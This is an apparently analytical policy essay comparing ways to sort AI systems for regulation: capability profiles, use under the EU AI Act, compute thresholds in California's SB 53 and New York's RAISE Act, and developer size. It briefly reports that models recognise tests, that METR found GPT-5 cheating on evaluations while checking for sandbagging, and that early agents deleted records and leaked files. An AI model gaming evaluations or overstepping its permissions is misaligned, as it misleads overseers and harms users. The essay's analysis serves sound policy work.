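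On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scales, Claude and ChatGPT-3.5 score the same only on generality. Claude scores one point higher on each of autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity, mainly because it can carry out long sequences of actions itself. A law based on these scales could easily cover Claude and exempt ChatGPT-3.5.

Converting the scores into the Future of Life Institute's tiers requires a cut-off for "strong", and the result depends heavily on it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was general but fell short of experts across a broad range of work, so its tier depends on its autonomy score. If a 3 counts as strong, it is a weak general agent in RT2, and its developer must register it and get approval. If only a 4 counts, it has one strong property and belongs in RT1, which doesn't require registration. But a cut-off of 3 also makes AlphaGo strong on autonomy. AlphaGo, which only plays a board game, is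 plainly strong on intelligence, so it would also be in RT2.

Requiring at least a 3 on both autonomy and efficacy would fix this. Claude and the Waymo car would count as autonomous, and AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5 would not. The institute's definition covers systems that perform many-step tasks "or" take complex real-world actions, and this change would in effect replace "or" with "and". Four examples are too few to show that the rule works, but it excludes systems whose actions have no consequences, which meets one of Schuett's requirements.

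### Whether the properties vary independently

Three separate ratings are useful only if they can differ, but many abilities of language models rise and fall together. In a 2024 paper, Ilić and Gignac compared 591 models on 12 tests and found that models good at one test tended to be good at the rest. The scores fitted a single general factor, similar to the one psychologists find in human test scores, plus a smaller factor for knowledge and reading.

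The Epoch Capabilities Index relies on the same pattern. It combines many benchmarks into one number using item-response theory, a statistical method that estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty together. The method would produce a single number even if models had several separate abilities, so the index doesn't prove that there is only one. Newer models also tend to have more computing power and better training, which would raise all their scores even if the abilities were unrelated, just as older children have both bigger feet and bigger vocabularies. In 2025, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found a second, weaker pattern in which some models, especially Claude models, were better at agent tasks than their overall score would suggest and worse at vision and mathematics.

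The size of the correlation matters more to a regulator than its cause. If a general model's score on one broad set of tests largely predicts its scores on others, its ratings for generality and intelligence will seldom disagree, and the second rating will add little. Separate ratings are more useful for specialised systems. AlphaGo is superhuman but extremely narrow, while a chatbot can be broad but mediocre, and a single score would not show that difference. A three-part profile is therefore most informative about the systems that are easiest to classify without formal testing.

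Autonomy is a partial exception because it involves both ability and permission. An agent's ability to finish long tasks alone probably improves along with its other capabilities. But whoever sets up the scaffold decides whether the agent is permitted to do so, and even the most capable model can be run without tools. Because permission varies independently of the other properties, even among general models, it is the part of the profile that adds the most information to a general test score.

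### When a score has legal consequences

Models can often recognise a test and may behave differently in ordinary use, which makes any measured threshold less reliable. When METR evaluated GPT-5 before release, it looked for deliberate underperformance, which would make the model look weaker than it is. With the help of AI that reviewed the model's reasoning, METR concluded that underperformance was unlikely but found many cases of cheating (METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025)), which makes a model look stronger than it is if undetected.

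A legal test would also change developers' incentives. They now want high scores, so they choose a good scaffold and allow plenty of computing. If a high score brought registration, approval and strict liability, a developer could stay under the limit by testing with a poor scaffold or stopping runs early, without falsifying anything. Independent testers who try hard to get the best out of a model would reduce this problem, but METR says one evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, including human review of suspicious runs. That is manageable for a few leading models, but not every time a customer connects one to new tools. For those customers, a regulator could check permissions instead, since the scaffold's settings show whether an agent can make a payment or delete a file, whatever its test score.

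## How does existing law sort these systems, and would another basis be better?

The European Union's AI Act sorts systems mostly by what they are for, with separate rules for general-purpose models. The California and New York laws sort them by the computing power used to train a model and the size of the company that trained it. These are the main AI laws in Europe and the United States, and none of them sorts systems by capability profile. Parts of the three-property scheme appear in these laws, but they rarely decide what a developer must do.

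### Two sorting rules in the AI Act

The Act regulates AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025). The Commission's 2021 proposal contained only the rule for systems. The Parliament and the member states' governments added the chapter on models during the negotiations.

The EU's AI Act judges the risk of an AI system mostly by its use. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine banned practices, such as social scoring and reading employees' emotions at work. The next tier is high-risk systems. Some are safety components of regulated products that need an independent assessment, such as certain medical devices. Others perform listed tasks in eight sensitive areas, including education, hiring and policing. Software that decides who receives a public benefit is high-risk, according to the European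 Commission's *Essential Services* page, while similar software that recommends films is not. Chatbots and image generators are subject to disclosure rules, and all other systems face no requirements. When the Commission drafted the Act, it estimated that this last group would include 85% of AI systems.

For this purpose, a system's use is the one its provider intends, which the European Commission's *Article 3* page defines by reference to the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents. A customer who uses a general chatbot to sort job applications can take on the provider's duties, but the company that made the chatbot may have no duties for that use.

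For models, the main dividing line is "systemic risk". Providers of models with this label must test them, reduce their risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose model gets the label if it has "high-impact capabilities", and the law presumes that any such model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has them. A provider can contest the presumption by showing that its model's capabilities don't create systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

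A developer can estimate training compute before it starts, using a standard approximation:

*FLOP* ≈ 6 × *parameters* × *tokens*

Parameters are the numbers a model learns, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well over the European threshold.

### Where the three properties appear

The Act's definition of an AI system covers machines that operate with "varying levels of autonomy". It doesn't specify a level, so a program that ranks job applicants and an agent that runs a warehouse both qualify. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which don't bind courts, warn against applying the definition mechanically.

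The EU AI Act relies more on generality. A general-purpose model must display "significant generality" and perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. Separate Commission guidelines from July 2025 give a rough test. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text, speech, images or video. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP only to transcribe speech or only to play chess doesn't qualify, because the set of tasks it can do is too narrow. A narrow model can't be classed as having systemic risk under the Act even if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, since that threshold applies only to general-purpose models.

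Excluding narrow systems makes sense for chess but not for biology. The criteria for designating models, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, include biological sequences among the types of input or output that the Commission should consider. But a tool that only designs viruses might never be assessed against those criteria, because it isn't general. Aguirre's narrow, passive virology system therefore falls outside the Act's rules for models, much as it ends up in a low tier of his own scheme.

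The test of competence is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", which means capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Models are compared with other models, so nobody has to choose human experts as the benchmark. But the standard rises as the leading models improve, so a model could stop qualifying while remaining as dangerous as it was on release.

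One of the designation criteria covers all three properties. It requires the European Commission to consider a model's benchmark results, how many tasks it can do without extra training, how well it learns new ones, its level of autonomy and the tools it can use. This is close to a capability profile, but it has no cut-offs, and the Commission weighs it against other factors such as the number of users. Agents have no category of their own, but the Commission advises that autonomy or tool use can be decisive in designating the model inside an agent.

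### What applies in December 2026

Much of the Act is in force, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the Act's most demanding rules for systems.

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Eight of the nine bans | February 2025 |
| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2025; August 2027 for models already on the market |
| Disclosure by chatbots; fines for providers of general-purpose models | August 2026 |
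| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems on the list of uses | 2 December 2027, previously August 2026 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028, previously August 2027 |

The requirements for automatic logs and human oversight of high-risk systems are among those postponed, partly because the technical standards companies were supposed to follow weren't ready. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published one, on quality management, and were still writing the rest.

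The delay could have lasting effects. A company that sells one unit of a high-risk system before the new date can keep selling the same design without meeting the requirements, until it changes the design significantly. Companies therefore have a reason to launch early, and possibly a reason to avoid a major safety improvement later.

The Omnibus also narrowed what counts as a safety component, leaving out AI whose only purpose is convenience or better performance, unless its failure would endanger people or property. AI in machinery will come under machinery law instead, as AI in cars already comes under vehicle law. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". Someone who wants stricter rules could agree that the Omnibus mainly bought time, since the basic method of sorting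 systems by use has not changed.

The Omnibus added "agentic AI" to the Act, in a list of codes that describe which technologies an inspection body is qualified to assess. The code is listed under "emerging AI technologies" and creates no duties for anyone who builds an agent.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to "frontier models", which are trained on broad data, designed for general output, adaptable to many tasks, and trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Every developer must publish a report when releasing a frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Developers that, together with their affiliates, have more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

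The law's definition of catastrophic risk is closer to a capability profile than its compute threshold is. The definition covers harm to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which a model does one of a few things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. Expertise and autonomy therefore affect which dangers a company must assess, but only once a model has passed the compute threshold.

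New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the legislature amended it in 2026 to follow California's definitions closely, including the 10²⁶ threshold and the revenue test. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and will require developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours. The federal government has been trying to override state AI laws, so neither statute's future is certain.

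The threshold in both states looks too high, because by Anthropic's account most of its 2026 models fall below it. A threshold of 10²⁵, like Europe's, would cover more of them. California's technology department must recommend updates to the definitions each year, starting in January 2027, but the legislature would have to adopt them.

### Three systems under these laws

If a large company's oracle had been trained with a different amount of compute, its legal duties would change, even if nothing else about the system were different. The same is true of changing only the job of a mediocre office assistant that a small company built on its own model, which took 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

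| System | AI Act in December 2026 | Added in December 2027 | SB 53 and RAISE Act | Gap or overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading program | Almost nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Financial law covers faults and runaway orders, but not tacit collusion |
| Oracle, 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Systemic-risk duties for the model; the chat service must disclose that it is AI | Nothing, unless the company offers it for a listed use | Nothing | Only Europe regulates the model |
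| Oracle, 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | The same | The same | Safety framework, published reports and incident reports | The company may have to report one incident to three authorities |
| Office assistant | Documents and a copyright policy for the model; disclosure for the assistant | Nothing | Nothing | No rule limits its permissions or requires a log |
| The same assistant, offered for sorting job applications | The same | Risk management, logs, human oversight and registration | Nothing | The duties depend on the job, not on what the assistant can access |

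The largest gap in these laws concerns the office assistant. It could delete a customer's records or send private files to a stranger, as early agents did, but nothing in these laws would have made its developer restrict its access. A new European directive partly fills this gap by making software producers liable for defects without proof of fault, for products sold from 9 December 2026. It covers lost data, such as family photographs, only if the owner didn't use the data for professional purposes, so a company couldn't use it to claim for lost accounts.

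A company's oracle and agent can also fall under both European sorting rules at once. If a company builds an agent on its own general-purpose model, it has duties for the model under one chapter and may have high-risk duties for the agent under another. The Omnibus reduced the overlap by putting the Commission's AI Office in charge of most such systems as well as the models. Other companies that use the agent still answer to national authorities.

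### Regulating by use

The best argument for regulating by use is that a crude system in a sensitive job can do serious harm. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025) gives examples. Toronto's beaches stayed open on 64% of the days when they should have closed because a tool for predicting unsafe water missed the danger. A sepsis warning tool used in hundreds of American hospitals missed two-thirds of cases. Both tools were weak on autonomy, generality and intelligence, since they gave advice rather than acting, had a narrow purpose and performed poorly. The Future of Life Institute's tiers would have put them in RT0, which carries no duties.

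Sorting systems by use also works well because regulators in medicine, finance and transport already know what can go wrong. They can ask for evidence about one task in one setting, the kind that made it possible to measure the safety of robotaxis.

Sorting systems by a list of uses works least well for general systems, because their developers can't predict every use and their customers find new ones. A provider can also describe its product as a general assistant and leave customers to apply it to hiring or medicine. A list of uses will also miss harms that aren't tied to any occupation, such as an agent deleting files or a chatbot helping a poisoner.

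### Regulating by compute

Developers know roughly how much compute they will use before training begins, so a compute threshold can be applied earlier than any test of a finished model. Compute is also a single number that an auditor can check against records of which chips ran and for how long. A threshold exempts almost every small company and university without an argument about what their models can do.

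Compute is a loose predictor of danger, and it is becoming less reliable. If better algorithms reduced the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a developer could match a 10²⁵ FLOP model two years later with about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. For this reason, the AI Act lets the Commission change the threshold. Under one of its recitals, published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, thresholds should be strong predictors of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk, which is difficult for a single number to achieve.

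Training compute also doesn't reflect changes made after training. The European Commission acknowledges that some models below the threshold may pose systemic risks because of their reach or scaffolding. Under its July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies another's model takes on the duties of a model provider if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training compute. Adding a scaffold uses no training compute, so turning an oracle into an agent this way never meets the test.

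Compute is therefore most useful for deciding which models to examine more closely. European law comes close to this, since a provider can contest the presumption that applies above the threshold and the Commission can designate models below it. The American statutes treat the threshold as a firm boundary, which makes an outdated one much more damaging.

### Regulating the developer

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment that the law should regulate the largest AI developers as organisations. The rules they propose could apply, for example, to developers that spend more than a set amount on AI research each year. Banks and insurers already face similar rules on how they manage risk across the whole business.

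The main strength of regulating the developer is that the rules can cover risks that arise before a model is finished or has users, including some of the worst. Thieves can steal a model, or a company can lose control of an unreleased agent inside its own systems. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before they reach the market, so the Act's duties are poorly suited to these risks. Rules for the developer can require good security and whistleblower protection whatever the company is training. A developer also can't escape them by splitting one training run into several, and the revenue or spending in its accounts is easier to check than a model's capabilities.

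Rules that cover only large AI developers miss other companies that can cause harm. A small company can build a dangerous agent on a downloaded model, and a trading firm can cause a crash without spending much on AI research. Spending would be a better test than revenue, which is a poor measure of danger. California's stricter duties depend on revenue, so a laboratory with billions from investors and no product would avoid them. Regulating by developer will also become less effective if the cost of copying frontier abilities continues to fall.

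### Regulating by capability profile

A profile describes what a system can do, regardless of how its developer trained or advertised it. Of these bases, only a profile directly reflects the change when an engineer gives an oracle a browser and permission to make payments. It also fits the theory that loss of control depends on a combination of abilities, rather than on a company's revenue or a product's stated purpose.

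Its greatest weakness is measurement, since inspectors can easily check only the permissions. Another weakness would remain even with better tests. A weak system can be dangerous because people rely on it, as the Toronto and sepsis tools show.

| Basis | How well it tracks risk | Ease of checking | Room for evasion | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Well for specialised systems, poorly for general ones | Easy if the provider states a purpose | A provider can describe the purpose vaguely | Good for known uses; new ones need adding |
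| Compute | Roughly, and less well over time | Easy with access to the developer's records | Efficient training and heavy computing after release | Poor without regular revision |
| Developer | Well for frontier research, poorly for small firms' products | Easy from audited accounts | Low revenue, or moving work to another company | Fairly good while frontier research stays expensive |
| Capability profile | Well for loss of control, poorly for weak systems in sensitive jobs | Easy for permissions, hard for the rest | Poor test performance on purpose, or approval steps that nobody takes seriously | The definitions last longer than the tests |

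These judgements suggest that the best basis for regulation depends on the system. Regulating by use is best for narrow autonomous systems, which have a stable job that a specialist regulator can understand. For frontier companies, rules about the developer are the most promising, with compute as an easy way to find models that need testing. A profile would add most for weak general agents, since neither their stated use nor their developer's size shows what they can reach.

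### Sorting by expected harm

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from a meeting of experts at Oxford, proposes sorting AI systems by how likely they are to cause harm and how severe that harm would be. In its illustration, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable, while for minor harm the figures might be 85% and 95%. Each tier has its own safeguards, and a system that stays in the worst tier despite them should not go on sale. Developers would classify each system repeatedly, from before training until after release.

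Capability tests can miss the dangers of a system with uneven abilities, and they show only the minimum it can do, since better prompting might reveal more. A harm estimate improves on a profile because it also includes who might misuse the system and how well society could respond. The same oracle could move to a lower tier if laboratories got better at screening orders for dangerous DNA.

The numbers are hard to estimate. If an oracle's chance of enabling an attack that kills 100,000 people is between one in a million and one in a thousand, the expected number of deaths is between 0.1 and 100, and the choice of tier depends on a guess. Caputo and colleagues recommend numerical estimates where the evidence allows, as it may for cyberattacks. Elsewhere they would use detailed scenarios, and if those fail too, capabilities. For the harms people fear most from general systems, their proposal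 may therefore end up relying on the capability tests it was meant to improve on.

### Liability graded by autonomy

*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), from the European think tank Interface, uses only one of the three properties, autonomy, as its main scale, and applies it to compensation rather than approval. It is modelled on British law on self-driving vehicles, which moves responsibility from the person in the car to the companies behind it once the car drives itself. Under that law, an insurer pays the victim quickly and then recovers the money from whoever was at fault.

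Interface proposes five levels for AI agents and would assign liability according to who has control. At levels 1 and 2, the user supervises closely and remains mostly liable. Responsibility starts moving to developers at levels 3 and 4, and developers bear most of it at level 5, where the agent decides and acts with very little human involvement. This approach would also give developers a reason to build approval steps and emergency stops, because these help show who was in control.

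Some of those steps might exist only to shift the blame. A developer could make its agent request approval hundreds of times a day, leaving the user formally in charge but no longer reading the requests. Courts would have to decide what the user could realistically have prevented. Summer Yue's inbox would be a hard case, because her agent's level would depend on whether a court looked at what she had ordered or what the software did.

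The scale also fits oracles badly. An oracle would rank at the bottom, which would make its user responsible for following bad advice even if the developer had trained it to flatter. Interface's proposal suits agents better, and works best alongside a separate duty for those who sell advice.

### A profile as the first screen

A capability profile could determine which rules apply to a system without setting the developer's duties by itself. A system containing a general model would fall under the rules for models. One that can spend money, delete data or operate machinery without approval would fall under rules on permissions, logs and emergency stops. A system with expert ability in a listed dangerous subject, such as virology, would need specialist testing even if it were narrow and passive.

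The AI Act already does the first of these by using "significant generality" to decide which models enter its separate chapter. Adding a screen for autonomy would close the gap for the office assistant, and one for dangerous subjects would close it for the virology tool. Neither screen would need a formula that combines the three properties into a tier.

Mistakes would also matter less. If a profile is itself the rule, a one-point difference in an autonomy rating can decide whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet needs official approval, whereas if the profile is used as a screen, the same difference would decide only whether someone examines the system's permissions. A regulator could reasonably send doubtful cases for examination, and developers would have less to gain from a low score.

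This works only if the screen can add duties but never remove them. If a weak result exempted a system, the Toronto beach tool would be exempt, so rules based on use have to apply regardless of the profile. Systems flagged by the screen also need a regulator or rules to cover them. Financial and vehicle regulators can already take on narrow autonomous systems, and Europe has an office for general models, but binding rules on what an agent may access are only starting to appear.
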